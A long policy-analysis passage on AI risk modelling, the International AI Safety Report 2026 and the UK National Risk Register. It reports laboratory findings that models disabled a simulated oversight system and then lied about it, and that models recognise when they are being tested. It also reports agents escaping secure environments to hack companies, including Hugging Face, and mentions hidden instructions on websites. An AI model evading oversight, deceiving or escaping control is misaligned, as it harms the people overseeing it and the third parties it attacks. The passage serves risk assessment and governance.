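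A second pathway involves no attacker. There is a 0.2 chance that a faulty software update disables the control system, and a 0.1 chance that the same fallback then fails. The risk from this pathway is 2%, which brings the combined risk to just under 3%. Halving the chance of a break-in lowers the combined risk by about half a percentage point, while halving the chance that the fallback fails lowers it by about one and a half points, because both pathways depend on the fallback.

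Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The company may have taken the 0.1 from its record of ordinary outages, when the fallback failed one time in ten. But an intruder who is already inside may be able to switch the fallback off. If that raises the chance of failure to 0.5, the risk from the attack is 5%, five times the original estimate. The priorities would also change, because a fallback with no connection to the main control system would then remove most of the risk.

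*Bayesian networks* are diagrams that show which events affect the probability of which others. Analysts can update them as test results or incidents come in. However, they require many probability estimates. For example, an event that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs a separate estimate for each of the eight combinations. Jackson and colleagues report that well-calibrated estimates of this kind are difficult to get from experts.

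### Seven ways for a policy to fail

Researchers can trace a policy's failure in the same way as a machine's. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests how well language models predict the effects of AI legislation, but its appendices describe an earlier system for finding the weak point in a proposed measure. The system uses seven pathways, each with historical precedents.

| Pathway | How the policy fails | Precedent |
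|---|---|---|
| Foreign free-riding | The actor that matters is outside the country's jurisdiction | Ships under flags of convenience |
| Enforcement gap | Officials can see a violation but cannot act on it | Delegated oversight of Boeing |
| Capability leakage | Theft or an insider takes a capability out of its holder's control | A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network |
| Open-weight proliferation | The public has copies that nobody can recall | Mirrored copies of Meta's Llama model |
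| Governance lag | The danger grows faster than institutions respond | The late declaration of an Ebola emergency |
| Rivalry acceleration | States cannot verify each other's restraint, so all speed up | The naval arms race |
| Systemic dependency | Many users rely on one component and have no fallback | The 2010 Flash Crash |

One of their examples is a rule that makes domestic cloud companies report large training runs. A developer can avoid it by renting computers abroad. Reporting agreements with other countries might help, but higher penalties at home would not, because they fall only on companies the rule already covers. Another example is a duty to report serious incidents to an authority that has no power to order a pause. Better reporting forms would give the authority more information but no way to act on it. Britain's AI Security Institute also lacks the power to order a pause.

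Le and colleagues criticise classifications of harm, including the MIT repository, for not showing which link in a pathway to break. Malicious use, for instance, can involve stolen models, published models or a regulator without powers, and each needs a different remedy. They think the repository's causal taxonomy also names a cause without identifying which link to break to stop the harm. This describes the repository's limits fairly, although Slattery and colleagues built it as a common reference, not a diagnostic tool.

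It is uncertain whether the seven pathways do better. Le and colleagues tested them on 26 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They used fixed rules to derive a pathway and a broken link from the facts of each incident, then classified the incidents again without seeing those answers. The rule-based pathway was among the top two choices in the second round for 20 of the 26 incidents, but it was the first choice for only 46%. The two rounds agreed on the broken link for about 19%.

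That test also assigned every incident to a pathway. When Le and colleagues allowed the answer "other", only 7 of the 26 incidents fitted any of the seven pathways. The rest were harms such as biased decisions, a wrongful arrest and a self-driving car crash. Le and colleagues consider this correct because they designed the scheme for governance failures rather than every harm from AI. But only three of the seven pathways appeared in the incident data, so the test gives little information about the other four.

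Le and colleagues also compared their approach with official inquiries into 11 failures, including Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal, in which people treated faulty computer records as reliable. A language model given only neutral facts picked the same failed link as the inquiry in 8 of the 11 cases, though it may have recognised some of the more famous ones. The researchers' own labels matched the inquiry in 4 of the 8 cases they had coded. Identifying the failed link is so far the least reliable part of the diagnosis, although it is the part a government most needs to get right.

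### Matching measures to steps

Once an official has found a promising step, the next task is to find a measure for it. Several of the researchers behind the MIT repository have begun a catalogue. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers. They tried sorting the measures by the risk addressed, by the people responsible and by stage of the lifecycle, among other schemes. A mixture of the lifecycle and the distinction between technical and human measures fitted the most, and they ended up with 23 subcategories in four categories:

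- **Governance and oversight**, such as board responsibility and protection for whistleblowers
- **Technical and security**, such as protecting a model's files from theft
- **Operational process**, such as testing, staged release and incident response
- **Transparency and accountability**, such as incident reports and access for outside researchers

Only 16 of the 831 measures did not fit. However, a list of measures does not show what each one is for. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their measures to risks, two do so implicitly, and four do not. Saeri and colleagues also found that documents use terms such as "red teaming" (trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses) for different activities carried out by different people.

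The catalogue has a larger gap when applied to the invented attack on the grid. It lists many measures to keep a capable model away from a hostile group, including model security and access management, but it has no subcategory for securing the electricity company's control system against outsiders, for backup generators or for hospital capacity. The closest is incident response and recovery, which mainly concerns failures and misuse of AI systems. An official who chose only from this list could easily overlook the fallback, the one step that both invented pathways depend on.

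### Objections and the modellers' replies

Nobody knows the probability that a hostile group will obtain a capable model next year, and multiplying the estimates for each step also multiplies their errors. If an analyst overestimates each of three steps by a factor of three, the result is 27 times too high. Wisakanto and colleagues address this by having assessors use broad bands instead of exact figures. Their scale has six levels of severity and nine levels of likelihood, from roughly one in ten or higher to less than one in a trillion. Assessors write down their evidence and assumptions. When they disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate they can still justify.

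Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the results will be imprecise and that another team might not reproduce them exactly, but they still prefer imprecise estimates to only calling a risk "plausible". Their argument is most convincing for choices within one pathway, because halving the fallback's failure rate halves the risk whether the total is 1% or 0.01%. Comparisons between pathways depend much more on the accuracy of the estimates, and keeping the highest estimate could favour whichever risk the assessors disagree about most.

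A model also leaves out every pathway that nobody thought of. Engineers can divide a power station into parts with known failure rates, but they cannot do this with a neural network, and an AI system may find routes to harm that its designers never considered. To find more pathways, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a long list of capabilities, areas of knowledge and kinds of access, and ask what would become possible if each reached its highest plausible level. The researchers accept that no method can find every pathway. The total for the listed pathways is therefore likely to leave out some of the risk. This strengthens the case for measures near the end of a chain, since a working generator also helps after an event that nobody predicted.

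A further difficulty is that attackers respond to defences. If the network company halves the chance of a break-in through its software, the group may start deceiving staff over the telephone, and the chance may soon return to 0.2. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing methods for measuring cyber risk assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, and do not allow for AI systems that attack on their own or for rapid gains in capability. Wisakanto and colleagues propose that organisations repeat an assessment after a major model update or the discovery of a new method of attack. This keeps the assessment current, but usually only after attackers have changed their approach. Before paying for a measure, a government can at least ask what an attacker would try next and whether the measure would still help.

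Slow harms fit these models worst. Chin notes that environmental damage from data centres has no single triggering event, because it builds up continuously. In the event entry for geopolitical conflict, Chin writes that it "could be triggered by any event", so officials have no specific event to prevent. Chin's suggested measures for this risk therefore deal much more with relations between states than with AI development.

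Wisakanto and colleagues offer terms for describing harms that build up or spread. In one of their examples, small biases in automated diagnosis accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar models, and doctors adapt their practice to the systems, until a group of patients receives worse care. They expect most estimates of such social steps to rest on structured expert judgement, because exact figures are rarely possible. Jackson and colleagues leave job losses and algorithmic bias out of their study and focus on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control.

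Measuring how far a slow harm has progressed may be more useful than estimating the probability of a final event. A government worried about the electricity network's dependence on AI could count the control rooms that can still restart the grid by hand, and set a minimum before the number falls too low.

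## The International AI Safety Report and its three categories

Few ministries can collect on their own the evidence needed to estimate the steps of a pathway or measure how far a slow harm has gone. Many governments share one source for it, the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on *general-purpose AI*, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task. Governments commissioned the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann et al., 2025), came out in January 2025, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) followed in February 2026.

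### Who writes the report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report's writing team of more than 30 people. A panel of advisers comments on the drafts. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated panel members for the 2026 edition, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Civil society groups and AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also review drafts. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat. The writers still had full discretion over the content, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it.

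The *International AI Safety Report* describes the evidence and the difficult choices it leaves, but makes no specific policy recommendations. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources repeats this caveat on its page *International AI safety report 2026*. This omission lets countries that disagree about regulation accept the same findings. However, in the chapter on managing risk, Bengio and colleagues do advise companies, writing that developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks". The choice of which risks to cover also influences what governments pay attention to.

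Evidence in this field goes out of date quickly. Bengio (2025) explained that the field moves too fast for a yearly publication when introducing the first Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a shorter report published between editions. The 2026 edition relies on evidence published before December 2025, so it covers no incidents from 2026.

### Malicious use

The report's three categories resemble misuse, accident and structural risk, a division dating back to 2019. Malicious use, the report's name for misuse, covers four risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, influence and manipulation, and AI-generated content for crimes such as fraud and blackmail.

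In one of the large experiments on manipulation, 1,242 people discussed trivia questions with either an AI system or another person, with financial incentives. Those who talked to AI changed their beliefs about the correct answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for those who talked to a person. Bengio and colleagues are much less sure about effects outside the laboratory, where a manipulator first has to reach people, who also hear competing views. AI-generated material makes up only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

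The International AI Safety Report finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. It is less clear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

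Biological weapons are harder to study, since a realistic experiment might break the law or a treaty. Researchers use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early trials found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and used older models. A more recent trial found that models without the usual safeguards gave substantial help. In another test, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Bengio and colleagues remain uncertain how much this adds to the danger, because an attacker also needs equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures.

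### Malfunctions

Malfunctions, the report's term for accidents, cover two risks. The writers are much more certain about the first, unreliability, which includes invented facts, faulty computer code and bad medical advice. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Such failures have already led to wrong diagnoses and financial losses, so there is little doubt that the risk is real. Many kinds of error have become less common, but Bengio and colleagues find that no combination of methods yet makes models reliable enough for critical uses.

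The second risk is loss of control. It would require AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The evidence on ability comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. This shows that the models had the ability, but it is weaker evidence of a tendency, because the researchers had more or less told them to let nothing get in the way.

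The International AI Safety Report judges that AI systems at the end of 2025 could not yet cause a severe loss of control. It also notes that the length of time agents can work alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

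### Systemic risks

The International AI Safety Report calls a risk systemic if it results from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. This meaning is close to "structural risk" and differs from that of "systemic risk" in EU law. The 2026 edition covers two such risks: effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

By one estimate, AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment, but losses have appeared in narrower groups. Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Other researchers found that employment had declined for young workers in the most affected occupations but not for older ones. Economists' forecasts differ largely because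 they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

Autonomy here means the ability to form one's own judgements and act on them. Three months after a group of clinicians started using AI to help find tumours, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6%. This is a measured example of the same kind of harm as control-room staff forgetting how to restart a grid by hand. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Bengio and colleagues describe the research on critical thinking as at an early stage, and consider it highly speculative that many small losses of autonomy could add up to a failure of institutions.

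### What the second edition left out

The 2025 and 2026 editions use the same three categories, but the 2026 edition covers less under them. It has no separate sections on bias, which the 2025 edition treated as a malfunction, or on several of the earlier systemic risks, including environmental damage, privacy, copyright and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. It adds a heading on autonomy. Part of the concern about market concentration remains in the chapter on managing risk, where Bengio and colleagues warn that one fault in a widely used model could spread through healthcare, finance and education at once.

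The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to what it calls emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because scientific understanding is thinnest there. The narrower scope was also meant to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. The panel's first findings covered seven areas and came out in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists human rights and environmental implications among them.

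This is a sensible division of labour for researchers, but it could mislead an official who uses the 2026 headings as a complete list. That official would miss biased decisions about policing or welfare, which Janjeva and colleagues treated as a separate pathway in 2023. The 2026 edition omits them as a choice of scope, which does not mean that the evidence has weakened.

### Acting before the evidence is in

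Bengio and colleagues present the whole report as help with an *evidence dilemma*. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

Early action can go wrong, as some rules based on computing thresholds show. These rules impose duties on a developer only if it used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than the rule's writers expected. Waiting is also risky, most clearly for biological weapons, because a government that waits for proof that AI can help a novice build one might get that proof only from an attack.

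Part of the delay is unavoidable, since it takes years to see how a technology affects jobs or skills. Other causes are easier to change. Companies withhold much of what they know about their models, and victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it. Tests before release predict real behaviour poorly, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. Reporting requirements and access for outside researchers would provide some kinds of evidence sooner, but would not remove the dilemma.

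Some AI companies have tried to deal with the dilemma by making *if-then commitments*, which are promises to apply specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protection against biological misuse. None had proof that the models were dangerous, but their tests could not rule it out, or had set off an early warning. The weakness of this approach is that the companies mostly choose their own thresholds. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

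### Layers of protection

The report discusses at length *defence-in-depth*, the use of several independent safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which fully prevents infection alone. For AI, a developer might filter a model's answers, monitor its users and train it to refuse dangerous requests, while a laboratory supplier checks who is ordering materials that could be used in a weapon.

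Defence-in-depth helps most when its layers do not all fail for the same reason. With an open-weight model, the refusals, filters and monitoring may all disappear at once, but the supplier's check still works because it does not depend on the model. According to the International AI Safety Report, defence-in-depth mainly addresses malicious use and malfunctions, and may do less for systemic risks.

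The outermost layer is society itself. Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Their examples include the following:

| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Regular checks for software flaws | Monitoring to identify occupations at risk |
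| Absorb | Contact tracing and quarantine | Isolating infected systems while backups run critical services | Unemployment insurance |
| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Rebuilding systems from offline copies | Retraining |
| Adapt | Stronger international rules on biosecurity | Incident reports that improve later defences | Lifelong learning |

Many of these measures make the evidence dilemma less severe because they are useful whatever causes the disruption. A government that stockpiles antibiotics early wastes less if its fears about AI prove wrong. This argument is weaker for measures that depend on a specific prediction. A ministry that retrains workers for the wrong occupations wastes money and the workers' time, and studies of retraining show mixed results even without that mistake.

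Bengio and colleagues are cautious about resilience for other reasons. There is little concrete evidence that most of the measures work against AI-related harm. Some defensive tools can help attackers, who can use software designed to find flaws for repair to break in. An unprepared sector can also slow another's recovery. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

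Funding for resilience is also short, because the benefits are spread across society and no single company has much reason to pay for them. Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

In the second Key Update, published in November 2025, Bengio had already warned that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm. Layering safeguards reduces the damage if a government relies on one that doesn't work, but someone still has to find out which ones do.

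### Cyberattacks by AI agents and the problem of overlap

Several of the report's risks do not fit within a single category. Manipulation comes under malicious use, but that section also discusses people who become dependent on a chatbot that nobody built to hurt them. If someone deliberately instructed an AI system to escape human control, the loss of control would also be malicious use. Hidden instructions on a website can make an AI agent act against its user, which can be seen as either an attack or a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues deal with such cases mainly through cross-references.

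Cyberattacks with little human direction are harder to categorise. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a break-in, with people involved only at critical decision points. This was still malicious use, because a person wanted the break-in and used AI to achieve it. According to the 2026 edition, nobody had at that time reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish.

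By the summer of 2026 that statement was out of date. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), describes how agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together before their July attack on Hugging Face.

The victims suffered a cyberattack, but the cause looks much more like a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues describe measures against malicious hackers, including spotting hostile requests and closing the accounts behind them, but these two do little to prevent attacks by a developer's own agents. Their discussion of loss of control is more relevant here, because it covers what an agent can access and what it has permission to do. The category makes little difference to the company under attack, because patched software and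 isolated networks help against both kinds of intruder.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that the categories should be kept separate because their harms arise in different ways and so need different governance. Under Xavier's framework, a public body would classify each use of AI as a misuse, malfunction or systemic risk, then consider how sensitive the sector is and whether a mistake can be undone. Documented harms would justify immediate safeguards. For emerging harms, the body would monitor them and decide in advance what would trigger action, such as a pattern of incidents that would lead it to suspend a system.

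Xavier does not test the framework or discuss cases that fall into two categories. A single category can also contain both documented and emerging harms. Malicious use includes fraud, which is well documented, and AI-assisted biological weapons, which are not. Malfunctions include bad medical advice, which a health ministry can already collect cases of, and loss of control, for which there are so far only forecasts and laboratory tests.

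Xavier's argument is therefore strongest if officials use the state of the evidence to decide when and how firmly to act, and the category to choose the measure and the people responsible for it. They don't have to pick only one category. A government could record the Hugging Face attack as a malfunction for the officials who oversee AI developers and as a cyberattack for those who protect networks, as long as each group knows about the other's work.

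## How the UK National Risk Register treats AI

British emergency planners usually work from the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) or its public version, the National Risk Register (NRR), rather than from categories of AI risk. The NSRA is the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, which range from floods to terrorism. An event like the Hugging Face attack would have to fit into this system, but it is not obvious where.

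The government separates *acute risks*, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from *chronic risks*, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. It also distinguishes malicious risks, such as terrorism, from non-malicious ones, such as floods and technical failures. Malicious risks correspond roughly to misuse, non-malicious risks include accidents, and many structural risks would count as chronic. The government treats AI as a chronic risk and assesses it separately, so AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes other risks worse.

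### How a risk gets its score

Each risk has a *lead government department* responsible for assessing it, planning for it and responding if it happens. Assessors describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), such scenarios make planners look beyond the most likely outcome while keeping preparations proportionate.

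Assessors then estimate the chance that the risk will occur within two years for malicious risks, because such threats can change quickly, and within five years for all others. They judge the impact across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences determine the overall impact score. Likelihood and impact scores both run from 1 to 5. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local organisations challenge the assessments, partly to prevent groupthink.

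| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

Likelihood scores on the shared scale are harder to compare because some cover two years and others five. Suppose a cyber attack has a 10% chance of happening within two years, and a flood has a 10% chance within five. Both score 4, but if the yearly chance stays constant, it is about 5% for the attack and 2% for the flood. Over five years, the attack would have a 23% chance, close to the top band.

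Verbal labels for likelihood add to the confusion, so it is safer to use the percentages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a likelihood of 5–25% as "highly unlikely", while the government's guide calls the same band "High" when it discusses a pandemic.

The scores go onto a matrix of likelihood against impact. Government departments, businesses and England's 38 Local Resilience Forums can use the matrix to decide what to prepare for first. The forums are partnerships of emergency services, local authorities and health providers, and each writes a register for its area. Norfolk's priorities include coastal surges, for example, while Gloucestershire's include the cyber security of local services.

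### The July 2026 edition

The government published the current register on 14 July 2026, with 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) counts seven new risks, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems. The guide also describes seven, but it leaves out the attack on police systems and includes accidental damage to the gas transmission network, serious disruption to the criminal justice system and a non-malicious disruption to data infrastructure. Together the two documents name eight new risks. The Cabinet Office may have counted one of them as a revision of an older entry.

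Interference in democracy is also new. It covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material and a worsening online information space. The government dropped one older risk, disruption to Russian gas supplies, because the UK now relies less on them.

The entries most relevant to AI have these scores:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
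| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on police systems | 5–25% | Moderate |
| National disruption to data infrastructure | 5–25% | Significant |
| Digital resilience failure | 5–25% | Significant |
| Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water | 5–25% | Catastrophic |

The digital resilience failure scenario draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in many countries. It includes the loss of communications, transport, border control and financial systems. Infosecurity Magazine gives an uncertainty range of 1% to over 25% for likelihood and moderate to catastrophic for impact, one band either side of the score in the table.

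All six of these risks could happen without AI. The government says AI can contribute by automating cyber attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and allows less skilled people to carry them out. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, similarly considers it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. Whenever the government updates the NSRA, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect that risk.

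This is a sensible way to treat a technology that contributes to many kinds of harm, but a risk's likelihood can easily change without changing its score. The lower limit of each likelihood band is five times that of the band below. If AI doubled the chance of a successful attack on a water company from 6% to 12%, the published score would still be 4, and a planner who checked the register only for changed scores would miss the increase.

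### An AI-assisted attack on a water company

The new entry for water infrastructure shows how this system handles a risk pathway that begins with AI. A group that wants to disrupt the water supply could use AI to help write malicious code, as in the attacks on American industrial controllers. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) refers to reported cyber attacks on water systems in at least seven US states in one month. In written testimony to a US House committee, Corman (2026) argued that society depends so heavily on unreliable technology that one person could now do society enormous damage.

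In the British scenario, an attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's physical equipment and releases destructive malware, leaving the company unable to monitor or control the equipment. A large population faces major disruption to its water supply and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months. Assessors put the chance of this happening within two years at 5–25%. A moderate impact means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

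The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) is the lead government department for water. The Drinking Water Inspectorate, which regulates water quality in England and Wales, does much of the preventive work. Its report *Drinking Water 2025* says that the larger companies have reported on their cyber defences every year since 2018, using a framework from the NCSC. The inspectorate audited every company's self-assessment in 2023 and 2024, then ordered two companies to improve their risk assessments. Every company is now under a legal notice to deal with its remaining cyber risks, and Ofwat, the economic regulator, has tied part of its price controls to compliance. These measures apply whether or not an attacker uses AI.

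If prevention fails, a water company needs a way to supply water without its computers. Faversham House's *Cyber attacks are ‘unavoidable’… how do utilities cope?* (2026) quotes a speaker named Charlesworth, who asks whether staff sent to a treatment works could still turn the pumps on by hand. Charlesworth also warns that a company that lost its whole system could not provide enough bottled water for its customers. The government's guide advises businesses to work out the minimum water they need. Hospitals, schools and care homes may be able to stay open with tankers or bottled water, but the usual response could be overwhelmed if hundreds of thousands of people lost their supply or the outage lasted for weeks. The authorities might then consider moving people to areas that still have water.

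This kind of cyber attack seems to come close to those conditions, so its moderate score is surprising. In the same edition, the government raised the impact of general water infrastructure failure to catastrophic, after finding that essential services would suffer much more than it had expected. The two scenarios may affect different numbers of people. But the catastrophic score is safer for deciding how many tankers to keep, because a hospital needs the same amount of water whatever has stopped the supply.

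### Preparing for consequences without knowing the cause

Much of British emergency planning follows the same reasoning. The government prepares for the *common consequences* of different risks, such as injuries or the loss of essential services, and keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that can help in any emergency. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, an earlier version of the register's entry on drinking water, states that burst pipes and extreme weather could both cut off the supply, and that limiting the effects would require broadly the same capabilities in either case.

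This suits AI well, because nobody has to settle whether an incident is misuse or an accident before ordering a water tanker.

This approach works less well for recovery. Engineers can repair a burst main and turn the water back on, but after a cyber attack they first have to be sure that the intruder has gone, because otherwise the attacker can stop the pumps again. Tanker drivers can deliver water without knowing the cause, but the people in charge need to know it fairly quickly.

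The earlier water entry assumes a regional event, so tankers and crews could presumably come from elsewhere. But an attacker who used AI to work at greater speed and scale might hit several companies in the same week, and they would all need the same tankers. In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticised British plans for generally addressing one crisis, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, and not several that happen together or set each other off. For example, a national power outage could cause water, sewage, fuel and communications to fail rapidly.

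Some harms also don't involve the loss of a service that government could replace. For example, a stockpile can't restore voters' trust in an election after a campaign of forged recordings. Measures against democratic interference have to be in place beforehand, and they depend much more on who is interfering and how than preparations for a lost service do.

### The dispute over a loss-of-control entry

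Loss-of-control scenarios are the strongest challenge to preparing only for consequences. In February 2026 the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition of the register would include them (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The security minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) included loss-of-control scenarios, but he did not say whether the next edition would.

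Loss of control was not among the new risks that the government named in July. The guide to the 2026 edition mentions AI only as a chronic risk and as an influence on other risks. The government keeps some highly sensitive matters out of the public register, so the classified NSRA may contain more.

Arguably, no credible scenario for losing control of AI fits the register's method for acute risks. An acute risk has to be a discrete event with a likelihood over two or five years, but there is no record from which to estimate the likelihood of a severe loss of control, and experts disagree widely about it. A mild scenario, in which an AI agent breaks into a company's network, looks much like the cyber attacks already in the register. An extreme one, in which humanity permanently loses control, would probably be excluded as too unlikely, and emergency services could do little about it. A gradual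 loss of control would count as a chronic risk.

Even the choice of assessment period would be awkward. The government uses five years for non-malicious risks and two years for malicious ones, because malicious threats change quickly. Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, which suggests the five-year period. But the agents looked for and exploited weaknesses much as human attackers do, so the reason for using two years may also apply.

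However, the government has included other risks in the register without a record of past cases. One is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified, with a likelihood of 5–25%. Another is a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which is in the matrix's 1–5% band. Disease X is an imperfect comparison with AI, because past pandemics give at least a rough idea of how often new ones occur. Nuclear miscalculation is a closer one, because assessors have to rely largely on judgement and a few near misses.

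An entry would also give the risk a lead department and a public scenario. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is for people who prepare for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary organisations. A hospital manager is far more likely to plan from it than from DSIT's AI risk register.

In October the Cabinet Office announced that it would explore changing the law to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. It warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to respond to, and that responding would require new expertise. If that is right, the register's existing cyber entries are not enough, because they do not prepare anyone for an intruder with no human operator to arrest or negotiate with.

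The two sides are partly arguing about different events. The objections are convincing for a permanent, worldwide loss of control, which the register could not usefully score. They are much weaker for a limited scenario in which agents escape from a company's systems, copy themselves across several cloud services and disrupt hospitals for a week while technicians try to find and shut down every copy. That is a discrete event with a plausible worst case, and it allows specific preparations, such as a way to disconnect affected services quickly. Its likelihood would be a rough judgement, as it is for some other risks in the register.

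### Criticisms of the method and the government's changes

The matrix gives very different risks the same score. A 6% chance and a 24% chance both score 4 for likelihood. The top impact level has no upper limit, so a pandemic that makes half the population ill falls in the same cell as the loss of drinking water, even though one could be vastly larger than the other. An AI catastrophe that killed most of humanity would also score 5 for impact, but would rank below both if its likelihood were under 0.2%.

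Relying on a single scenario for each risk can be worse, because planners may prepare for little else. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's 2011 strategy concentrated on influenza. Officials expected the disease to spread, so they planned mostly to cope with it and gave too little attention to stopping it. Covid-19 needed testing and contact tracing on a scale that nobody had prepared. In the UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the responsible minister described a review of national resilience as a direct response to the inquiry's report. The 2026 edition covers unknown pathogens, and the guide warns that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the scenario's 50%.

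Planners could repeat the mistake with AI. The CrowdStrike outage behind the new entry on digital resilience came from one faulty update, which engineers could identify and correct. An AI agent that responded to attempts to remove it would cause a different kind of outage. Comparing two or three scenarios with different causes would show planners which preparations work for all of them and which work only for a repeat of the 2024 outage.

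The register's short assessment periods also draw criticism. It looks only two or five years ahead, while The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026) reports a July warning from the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, about the next ten years. The shorter periods may be long enough for cyber attacks, since the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But a country that waited until a risk was two years away would have little time to replace old control systems or train staff to run a plant by hand. The government assesses longer-term changes separately as chronic risks, which works only if that assessment influences what departments build and buy now.

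The UK Government's (2026) report on the Resilience Action Plan describes continual updates to its risk assessments. In *National Security*, Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in March that every update encourages policymakers to look for linked and compound risks. A large home defence exercise in 2027 will test the response to hybrid attacks, which can combine cyber attacks with physical sabotage and disinformation. These steps address some of the Lords committee's concerns, although the committee still found in November that the government appeared complacent.

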